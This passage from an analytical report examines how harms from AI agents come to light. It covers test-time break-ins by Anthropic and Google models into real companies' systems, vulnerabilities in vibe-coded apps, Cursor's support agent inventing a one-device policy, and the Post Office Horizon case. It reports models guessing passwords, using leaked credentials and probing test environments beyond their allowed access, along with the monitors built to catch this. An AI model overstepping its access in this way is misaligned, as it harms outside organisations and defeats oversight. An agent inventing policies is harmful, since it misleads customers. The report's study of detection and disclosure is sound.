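At first, Anthropic's investigators also accepted the model's account. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic found the harm within a day of starting to look, but took about six more weeks to reach this explanation of the models' behaviour.

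Since July, Anthropic has built monitors that block an action before it runs if a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Like the search of 481 million transcripts, the monitors were developed after the cases they are tested on, which gives them an advantage.

### METR's investigation

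By 9 September, METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR can therefore study the known cases and look for others that Anthropic's searches missed. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR appears not to have published a report on the incidents by early December 2026, though it has published two other pieces on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on much deeper access but concerned how far AI is speeding up research.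 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for that assessment, to protect information that could help competitors. If the incident investigation runs into similar limits, outsiders may learn METR's conclusion without being able to check how thorough the searches were.

### Google hears from its testing partner

Irregular's tests had also led Google's Gemini into the systems of three companies in May 2026. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a mix-up much like the one involving Opus 4.7, in which a fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company's systems and used credentials it found in a public repository to get into the other two. According to Google, the model stopped each time once it identified the company as real.

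Google learned of the break-ins from an outside company, Irregular, roughly 8 to 13 weeks after they happened. Irregular's spokesperson said it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July.

Irregular had probably not known for long, since Anthropic told it about the Claude incidents on 27 July. OpenAI's statement of 21 July may therefore have led to the warning to Google, by way of Anthropic and then Irregular. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it, because Irregular was also conducting its own investigation.

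*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in late July. However, Anthropic seems to have informed Irregular about Anthropic's first three incidents.

Irregular was in a good position to notice the problem earlier because several laboratories' models ran in its environments. Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, including how to run tests that typically had internet access. This may explain why the traffic did not cause concern. If Irregular's staff expected models to be online, a connection to an outside website would have looked normal to them, while Anthropic's staff had no reason to look for one.

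The public found out on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported the break-ins and Google confirmed them. By then Google had known for about seven weeks. It had not disclosed the hacks because it felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google also says the hacks did no damage. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

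Heather Adkins, Google's security vice-president, says in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google made sure the three companies knew about the incidents. This helped the parties that might have had something to repair, but not other operators, who could have used the details to check their own tests.

| Incident | Action | Operator's discovery | Channel | Made public |
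|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | Retrospective audit | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | Retrospective audit, after staff found the missing transcripts | 9 September |
| Google, all three | May | Late July | External notification | 18 September |

### What an audit depends on

Anthropic could find a January break-in in August because it still had the transcript. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That rule did not apply to these tests, but a laboratory that deleted transcripts after exactly six months would have lost this one by the end of July. Victims of ordinary data breaches often find that the logs they need no longer exist.

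The search must also include the right records. In July, Anthropic started from the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it didn't know about all of them. The break-ins had happened only because the company was wrong about which environments were sealed off from the internet, so it was risky to rely on its beliefs about access when choosing what to read. The later search avoided this problem by starting with all available records and narrowing them down using signs of internet access in the transcripts.

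Someone then has to supply a question specific enough for software to test across 141,006 transcripts, such as "Did Claude reach the internet from a place that should have been sealed?" rather than "Did anything go wrong?" The search will miss any harm the question doesn't describe. For instance, a model that deleted a colleague's files inside the test network would leave no public web address for the first stage to find.

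Finally, someone needs a reason to start searching. Anthropic already had the transcripts and models that could read them, and the work took two days once it began. The reason came on 21 July, when OpenAI showed that such a break-in could happen. Regular audits would not depend on another company reporting an incident, but each search would cost money, and most would find nothing.

### How one disclosure leads to another

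When one company discloses an incident, other operators learn what to look for and can more easily justify the search. Before July, an Anthropic employee who proposed rereading 141,006 old transcripts for break-ins would have had to argue from a hypothetical risk, but after OpenAI's statement the employee could cite a real case at a similar company. When Anthropic published on 30 July, it urged other laboratories to review their records.

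On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so searching for unexpected connections would have been the wrong way to find these actions. The same month, Meta disclosed a break-in during one of Irregular's tests.

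Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January and April, and Google's did so in May, before the cluster of announcements in the summer of 2026. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sharp rise from July to September, but that rise would largely reflect when people started looking, not when AI agents began breaking into companies.

Constantin argues that the cases at the four laboratories were one problem at one supplier, rather than four companies separately losing control of their models. This fairly describes how the models got online, but Anthropic's later analysis shows that it doesn't fully explain what they did there. The shared supplier also matters for discovery, because operators can warn one another through it, as apparently happened here. An operator with a different supplier has to rely on what others publish.

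Google's seven weeks of silence probably made little difference to Irregular's other clients, who had already been warned, but it deprived everyone else of useful information. A company that builds its own hacking tests, for example, could have learned in early August that a second developer's model had attacked a real business because an exercise had used that business's name. It could then have checked its own fictional companies against real web addresses.

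### When the duty to report begins

Two laws that might seem to require earlier disclosure start their deadlines only after someone has discovered the harm.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

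The definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic reports no injuries and no attempts to conceal evidence, so none of its four incidents clearly qualifies. These thresholds also make it easier to understand Google's view that it had no need to disclose, although they apply to reports to the state, not public announcements.

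Article 73 of the EU's AI Act bases its reporting deadlines on both discovery and attribution. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

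The Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 73 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so when it takes practical effect for a given provider depends on the final form of that postponement. Article 73 also fits the cases here poorly, because the Act largely exempts testing before a product's release. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but they too can report only incidents they know about.

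A 15-day reporting deadline for the January break-in would have begun no earlier than August, when Anthropic found the transcript. If the company had never looked, no deadline would have begun. An operator that searches its records thoroughly therefore takes on reporting duties and bad publicity that a less thorough competitor avoids. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to search old transcripts.

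Lawmakers could instead count from the day a reasonably careful operator would have found the harm, as the English limitation period for hidden damage partly does. Regulators would then have to decide how much searching is reasonable. Anthropic's July search would be hard to judge, because it was fast and large but left out the transcript of the oldest break-in.

The affected organisations also depend on discovery. If the company whose user data Opus 4.7 copied is subject to the GDPR, its 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach would start only when it became aware of the intrusion. Unless its own staff had noticed, it could not have known before Anthropic contacted it.

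## Flawed code written by agents: reports from outside researchers

Searching old transcripts works best when the agent did something conspicuous, such as connecting to a stranger's server. If a coding agent fails to restrict who can read a database, its transcript looks like any other finished job's. The application runs normally, and its owner and users may not notice that strangers can read their data. Often the first person to notice is an outside security researcher.

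### Moltbook and Lovable

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code". He built it by "vibe coding", which means describing the software to an AI agent and accepting the code it writes, often without reading it.

On 31 January researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that within minutes they found a way to read and change the entire database without logging in. The site's pages contained a public database key, which is normal and safe if the owner has also set rules about which rows each visitor may see, but Moltbook had no such rules.

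Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC and sent the details 18 minutes later. The first repair, at 23:29, closed the most sensitive tables. Wiz kept testing and found at 00:31 that anyone could still edit posts, and at 00:50 that more tables were open, including one with 29,631 email addresses. The last repair came at 01:00. If Wiz had stopped testing after the first repair, the maintainer might have believed the problem was solved.

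If the rules were missing from the start, the fault took about three days to discover. Fixing it took about three hours. Moltbook had gone viral that week, which probably helped, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently. In its account, Wiz doesn't say whether anyone malicious had copied the data first.

A year earlier, researchers had found similar faults in sites built with Lovable, a platform whose agent creates web applications from written descriptions, but the repair went badly. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes extracting the email addresses of about 500 users from Linkable, one of these sites. Matt Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then ran an automated check of 1,645 sites in Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules on 170 (10.3%).

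| | Moltbook | Sites built with Lovable |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 28 January 2026 | Different for each site |
| Finding | 31 January 2026 | 20 March 2025 (Linkable), 21 March (the other sites) |
| Notice | 31 January, to the maintainer | 21 March, to Lovable |
| Repair | 1 February | Still inadequate on 29 May, according to Palmer |
| Exposed | 1.5 million agents' access tokens, about 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations | About 500 email addresses at Linkable; no total for the 170 sites |

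Lovable confirmed receipt of Palmer's email on 24 March but didn't otherwise reply. On 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir found the same flaw and posted about it publicly. Ten days later Lovable released a security scanner, which checked whether a site had any access rules but not whether they worked. On 24 May Palmer could still read Linkable's data and insert a record falsely marked as paid. The researchers published the flaw on 29 May, 69 days after their first email.

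The delay came partly from a disagreement about who was responsible for the flaw. Lovable ran the agent, but its customers owned the sites. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, notes that Lovable disputes the flaw because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its application's data. On that view, it was up to the owners of the 170 sites to act. Palmer says Lovable had not notified users by the time the flaw became public, so many owners may not have known about it.

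### Counting flaws and establishing who wrote them

Researchers and software companies list security flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The best public count of entries traced to AI-written code is *Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's SSLab, which lists 78 from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The count is now more than eight months old and almost certainly out of date. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new CVE entries of all kinds from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

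Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the laboratory determines whether an AI tool wrote flawed code. The software starts with the fix for a known flaw and traces the faulty lines back through the project's history to the commit, or recorded change, that introduced them. It then searches that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model assesses whether the commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

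This method works only if the AI tool left a signature in the code and the signature is still there. OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. The laboratory's Hanqing Zhao says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that someone has removed most of the AI traces, so the team can confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimates the true number of cases at five to ten times the 74 confirmed at the time, or roughly 370 to 740.

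The method also can't trace flaws in closed-source code or flaws without a public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had a public fix, so 78 out of 46,831 is a poor estimate of the share of flaws that agents cause. The method would probably miss the Moltbook flaw, which was in a database setting rather than in a published project's code.

Even a surviving signature may not prove that an agent wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes its cases as "candidate" AI-associated fixes rather than fixes verified as machine-written. For example, a file of instructions for a coding agent shows that a project has prepared for or adopted an agent, but not that the agent wrote the lines in question.

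The alternative is to recognise AI-written code by its style. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) did this for more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries, and according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao's team is building similar models. A classifier can identify AI-written code by style even when its signature is gone, but it will also mislabel some human code, especially when people edit an agent's work.

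The Radar's monthly figures rose quickly in early 2026. Georgia Tech found about 18 cases in the last seven months of 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives six for January, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The cases are dated by disclosure, so the rise could reflect more agent-written code, more people searching it for flaws or more tools signing their commits.

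Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, instead started with applications that agents had written and searched them for flaws. An application qualified only if an agent had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. They randomly chose 200 of the 984 qualifying web applications that were live on the internet and had AI auditors read the source code. Software and then two human experts checked the findings.

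They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about 15 times the Radar's total, and 91% of the 200 applications had at least one. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information. All the applications had public source code, so the rate may be different for closed-source ones. But the two counts suggest that the Radar contains only a small fraction of the flaws a determined outsider could find.

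### Why outsiders look, and whether owners answer

Outsiders find most publicly recorded software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, examined about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Individual researchers found 52.6% of them, other organisations 16.5% and the software maker's own staff 4.0%. The finders of the rest are unknown. The true share for internal staff is probably higher, because Mosk credited them only when there was explicit evidence, and companies can fix their own flaws without publishing them.

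Outside researchers can sometimes find flaws without the source code. Wiz examined only what Moltbook's site sent to every visitor. RedAccess, a security company, found more than 5,000 web applications built with AI tools that exposed sensitive company or personal data, according to OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026). But some flaws can't be seen from outside. Palmer's script looked only at homepages, so it could not have found data exposed behind a login.

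Researchers also need a reason to spend time on a product. Many large companies pay bounties for valid reports, and finding a flaw in a famous product brings publicity. Palmer and Low worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable and so stood to gain from showing that Lovable's sites were insecure. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but the Palantir engineer's independent discovery supports their main claim.

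Mosk's study shows how readily outside researchers move to code where they can find more flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Outside researchers, who did not have the model, then had to compete with those companies' own searches. Researchers who had previously worked only on these companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterwards and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. An obscure application with no bounty may benefit a little from this shift, but researchers still have more to gain from working on other software.

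AI also reduces the effort needed to search for flaws. Deng and colleagues' four AI auditors used about 39 minutes of computing time per application. Lbath and colleagues found that 10,326 different people and organisations received credit for CVE entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. If the effort keeps falling, researchers may routinely scan applications that nobody would have bothered to examine by hand.

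A report of a flaw helps only if the person who receives it understands it. On 3 March 2026 a researcher used Lovable's bounty programme to report a flaw in the platform itself. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, Lovable protected new projects but not existing ones, and closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. Lovable later said that its bounty partner, HackerOne, had closed reports because staff there thought public projects' chats were meant to be visible. The supplier's statement in the duplicate-payment example was likewise received but mistaken for something normal.

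Poor reports make this more likely. The security company JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVE entries from a single source described flaws an AI had invented (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The fake entries still reached the US government's database. An owner who spent a week checking imaginary flaws will probably read the next report less carefully.

Lbath and colleagues compared the outcomes of reports from different programmes. Outside maintainers fixed 94% of the flaws in 87 selected reports from Big Sleep, Google's flaw-finding agent. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers, who had fixed 5% by November 2026. The programmes' reports differ in age, severity and accuracy, so the way of reporting doesn't explain the whole gap. Even when owners respond, repairs can take months. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings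 to software makers, the median time from report to repair has been 96 to 119 days every year since 2016.

### Scripts that no outsider sees

Suppose an office manager asks an agent for a script that backs up the company's contracts every night. The script skips any file with an accented letter in its name but still writes "backup complete" in its log. Outside researchers can't inspect the script, would earn nothing by doing so, and have no address at the company for reporting flaws in it. The manager discovers the flaw when a disk fails and the contract with Société Générale is missing from the backup.

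Outside researchers therefore can't reveal much about how often private scripts go wrong. A colleague could review the script, and the company could compare the number of files on the disk with the number in the backup, but someone inside the company would have to do these checks. The first outsider to read the script might be an intruder, who has no reason to report the fault.

Private scripts also cause harms that security researchers don't usually look for. A script that calculates holiday pay wrongly may be secure. Even if the company published the code, a researcher looking for ways to break in could miss the error because they wouldn't know how much holiday pay the employees were due.

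### Human-written code hides flaws for years too

Human programmers also leave flaws that go unnoticed for a long time. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from GitHub, found that a flaw typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years, before disclosure. According to the report, this figure probably overstates the delay, because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, even if some early versions did not contain the flaw.

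Estimates of how long a flaw lasted depend heavily on how its introduction is dated. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) traced 549 repaired flaws in Android back to the lines of code that the repairs removed. Counting from the latest plausible date of introduction gave lifetimes of roughly 300 to 800 days, and counting from the earliest gave 700 to 2,200 days.

Most agent-written code is too young to contain a four-year-old flaw, so comparing these figures with Moltbook's three days does not show that agents' flaws are found faster. Suppose half of all flaws are found within 218 weeks, and that an undiscovered flaw has the same chance of being found every week. After one year, researchers would have found only about 15% of the flaws in a new batch of code, and the median age of those flaws at discovery would be about 25 weeks. Flaws would seem to be found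 quickly because the statistics would leave out the 85% not yet discovered.

Better searching can distort the figures for older code too. Lbath and colleagues found that monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025, counting only flaws in code they could date. Each of these discoveries raises the average lifetime of known flaws, even though fixing them makes the software safer. The age was available for most entries about the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but for only 2 to 3% of the others.

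Researchers can already compare how often agents and humans introduce flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) ran an automatic scanner on code before and after each commit and found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, against 0.12 in commits by humans alone. Not all of a scanner's warnings are real flaws, and the figures don't show how long any of them lasted. But if agents introduce flaws at a higher rate and also write more code, there will be more undiscovered flaws at any given time, even if each lasts no longer than a human's.

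A fair comparison of lifetimes would follow agent-written and human-written code of the same age, in similar projects, with equally thorough searches for flaws. The existing studies fall short of this. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI tools had introduced, ranging from untidy code to security flaws, and found 22.7% still present, some after more than nine months. This follow-up is short compared with 218 weeks.

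*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares how long human and agent code lasts before someone modifies it, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers count lines and group projects. It detected no difference in the 31 projects that contained both human code and code by Devin, a coding agent. With so few projects, it could have detected a difference only if people modified one kind of code at about three times the rate of the other.

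## Customer complaints: Cursor's support agent and the Post Office's Horizon system

Outside researchers can test a public website, but they rarely see the emails that a company's support agent sends. Customers see them, and a wrong answer or a wrong bill gives them a reason to complain. Customers also supply some of the tips that expose fraud. But complaints reveal a harm only if customers know enough to object and somebody at the company takes the complaints seriously.

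### Cursor's invented policy

Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere. In the week of 14 April 2025, some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them, who posted as BrokenToasterOven and switched between a desktop, a laptop and a remote machine, emailed Cursor's support. A quick reply signed "Sam" said that the logouts were intended, because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The user did not suspect that Sam was an AI agent, according to AI Global Tech (2025).

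Cursor had no such policy. The logouts apparently came from a timing fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

The user described the exchange on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) recounts that the news spread rapidly among developers and that some reported cancelling their subscriptions. One wrote that their whole workplace was dropping Cursor. The company replied on Reddit three hours later, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025). Co-founder Michael Truell wrote "We have no such policy" and blamed the support agent.

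Truell later said that Anysphere had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI-written support emails. Engineers also fixed the login fault. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes The Register's account of these steps.

The three hours are the time between the public complaint and the correction. The latency may have been longer, because several users had received the same answer by email and the published accounts don't give the date of the first email. Anysphere could have searched its sent mail for phrases such as "one device" to find everyone the agent had misinformed. Truell did not mention such a search in the posts that The Register quoted.

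The user's first complaint was accurate and went to the right address, but the agent that handled complaints there presented the login fault as a policy. If the user had accepted that answer and said nothing more, Anysphere might not have learned of the fault or the false policy for some time. The company found out because the user complained again, in a place where the agent wasn't answering.

The users were also wrong about the cause. They were complaining about an unpopular policy that they thought Anysphere had introduced. Their mistake didn't matter, because Truell knew the company's policies and could see at once that the email was false.

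### Horizon's false shortfalls

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began to equip its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon did not use AI.

At the end of each accounting period, the manager counted the branch's cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If Horizon's figure was higher, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected the manager to pay it.

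Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In one fault that the High Court examined in 2019, the screen froze while a manager was recording a cash delivery, and each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches, going back to 2010.

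Reconciling the cash with Horizon's figure exposed the difference, usually within weeks, but didn't show which of the two was wrong. In the case of the double payment to the packaging supplier, the accountant could trust the bank statement and look for the error elsewhere. A branch manager had only the cash and Horizon's figure. The Post Office trusted Horizon, so it concluded that the manager had stolen the money or lost it through carelessness.

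No money was missing until the manager paid the Post Office money that the branch didn't owe, but the Post Office thought that it was the affected party and that the manager had caused the loss. A third record, such as the sending branch's receipt for a single delivery of £8,000, could have settled the matter, but only if somebody at the Post Office had been willing to doubt the software.

Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in north Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall of about £6,000 in December 2000. He refused to accept liability, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Many branch managers later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. They had no easy way to check this until May 2009, more than eight years after Bates's first shortfall, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the accounts of seven of them. Cursor's users found one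 another in a few hours because they already shared a forum.

Bates and more than 550 others eventually sued. On 16 December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. He found that the first version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

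By then prosecutors, often the Post Office itself, had wrongly taken about 1,000 subpostmasters to court (The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*). The Post Office held thousands of people responsible for shortfalls that Horizon had caused. Some lost small sums and others went to prison (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published on 8 July 2025, links at least 13 suicides to the scandal, and at least 59 more people contemplated suicide (Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*).

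### When did the Post Office know?

The latency is 19 years if measured from Bates's first shortfall to the judgment. But the judgment is a late end point, because people inside the Post Office knew about faults in Horizon much earlier.

The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of error (Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). He also found that a number of senior people did know of bugs in the first version, yet "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025)).

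Strictly defined, discovery would require knowing that a bug caused a particular manager's shortfall, not just that the software had bugs. But anyone who knew about the bugs had a reason to investigate each complaint, and no good reason to assure a court that the figures were reliable. Calling the whole 19 years "latency" therefore makes the case look like slow detection, when for part of that time the operator had information it declined to act on.

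The law made it easier to disbelieve the branch managers. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's fault records, which the managers did not have.

Accepting a complaint also required much less of Anysphere than of the Post Office. Truell could check in a minute whether the policy existed, and admitting the mistake meant apologizing and giving a refund. The Post Office would have had to investigate a large computer system, repay money and reopen convictions. Anysphere's customers were also leaving by the hour, while the Post Office's branch managers couldn't easily leave, since many had put their savings into their branches.

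### The complaint chain

A harm is discovered through a complaint only if the affected person notices it, blames the operator for it, complains, and reaches someone who is able to act and believes the complaint.

| Link | Invented example | Cursor | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 0.5 | Yes, on switching computers | Yes, at the next count |
| Blames the operator | 0.4 | Yes, though for a policy it didn't have | Some did; others suspected themselves or their staff |
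| Complains | 0.5 | By email, then in public | Many called the helpline; others paid and kept quiet |
| Reaches someone able to act | 0.6 | Not by email; within hours on Reddit | Seldom |
| Finds belief | 0.5 | Immediately | For most, only after the 2019 judgment |

In the invented example, an airline's agent wrongly refuses refunds. Half of the affected passengers notice that the airline owed them money. Of those, 40% blame the airline and not, say, the booking site. Half of the remaining passengers complain, 60% of the complaints reach an employee who can act, and the employee believes half of what arrives. Each figure is a share of the people who got through the previous link, so the figures multiply:

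0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03

The airline receives a complaint that it recognises as valid for 3% of the wrong refusals. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 passengers a month, the airline gets six such complaints a month. If these arrive at random and passengers complain promptly, the first comes after about five days on average.

At a small airline where the agent wrongs five passengers a month, the same chain produces 0.15 recognised complaints a month. The first takes nearly seven months to arrive on average, and there is about a one in six chance that a whole year passes without one.

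On average, each airline will have wronged about 33 passengers (1 ÷ 0.03) by the first recognised complaint. The large airline finds the fault 40 times sooner only because it wrongs passengers 40 times faster. A short latency therefore doesn't show that the operator listens well, since it can come from a high rate of harm.

In this chain, improving how customers assign blame would help most. If every passenger who noticed the loss blamed the airline, there would be two and a half times as many recognised complaints. If every complaint reached someone able to act, the number would rise by only two thirds. Anysphere's labels on AI-written emails should help with blame, because a customer who knows that an agent wrote the answer has more reason to question it.

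The arithmetic holds only if staff judge each complaint separately, so that one employee may believe a passenger even after a colleague has disbelieved another. At the Post Office, disbelief was closer to a policy. If the large airline's staff had a rule that the agent's refusals are always correct, 12 complaints a month would still reach someone able to act, but all 12 would fail, and doubling the number would make no difference.

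A more sensible operator would believe complaints more readily as similar ones accumulate. One branch with an unexplained shortfall might have a careless manager, but dozens of unrelated branches with the same problem point to the software. The Post Office was in the best position to see this pattern because it received every complaint, while each manager saw only their own case.

### How often customers notice first

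Cloud computing companies record how they learn of each fault in their services, so their data show how often people notice faults that monitors missed. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents in generative AI services, such as the one that gives business customers access to OpenAI's models, with an equal number from Microsoft's other services.

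People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors raised the rest. The people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so the customers' share must be lower than 38.3%, but the study doesn't give it.

Part of the gap was probably because the services were new. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The gap may have narrowed since then, although *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still cites the 38.3% figure as evidence that automated detection isn't enough.

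Another part of the gap is likely to last longer. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, the service returned a result without an error message, but the result was bad or a content filter had wrongly blocked or passed something. Users often reported these incidents. A monitor that counts failed requests can't detect them, because no request has failed. Such a monitor would also have missed the problem with Cursor's email about the one-device rule, since the agent answered promptly and the message was delivered.

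Engineers had to pass 14.3% of the human-reported AI incidents from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors, because an automatic alert usually names the faulty service. But people raised fewer false alarms about the AI services than monitors did, 6.6% against 11.0%. On these figures, operators have more reason to doubt an alert than a complaint.

Chen and colleagues measured how long engineers took to contain an incident but not how long anyone took to notice it. The best evidence on detection times is an older Microsoft study. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) examined incidents across 306 services in 2022. Monitors detected 96.7% of them. Incidents reported by customers took on average about 10.7 times as long to detect as those caught by monitors, and incidents reported by engineers took about 10 times as long. About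 a tenth of the customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times the monitors' average.

Microsoft did not publish the times in hours. If its monitors took a hypothetical five minutes on average to detect a problem, customers would have taken about 54 minutes, and nearly four hours or more in the slowest tenth of cases.

Customers tend to report faults that the monitors have missed, and those may be harder to see, so these ratios don't show that replacing customers with monitors would make detection ten times faster. The averages also leave out the fastest and slowest 5% of incidents. This is a reasonable way to keep a few extreme values from dominating, but it excludes the harms that were discovered latest. The database also omits incidents that neither a monitor nor a person ever reported.

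The shares are uncertain too. People reported at most 3.3% of incidents in the 2022 data but 13.7% in the newer study's comparison group. Both figures come from Microsoft, but the studies cover different periods and samples. Ganatra and colleagues also found that some services' monitors produced large numbers of alerts that nobody investigated, and each such alert can raise the monitors' share without revealing any harm.

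Ordinary engineering is part of the solution. Ganatra and colleagues reviewed 579 repairs that followed late or missed detection, and in about 40% of them engineers added a new monitor or alert. Almost half of these new monitors checked for something specific to one service. Engineers can usually write a check for a fault only after someone has experienced it or at least thought of it.

### Evidence from AI systems

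There is less evidence on who first notices AI agents' errors, but it points the same way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows 22 silent failures in a single agent system in daily use. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of them, through reactions such as "this digest looks shallow" or a complaint that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. The system's users inspected its output every week, so ordinary customers would probably have missed more.

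Automated tests caught almost none of the 22 silent failures. This is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because the count excludes any fault they caught before it could become a silent failure.

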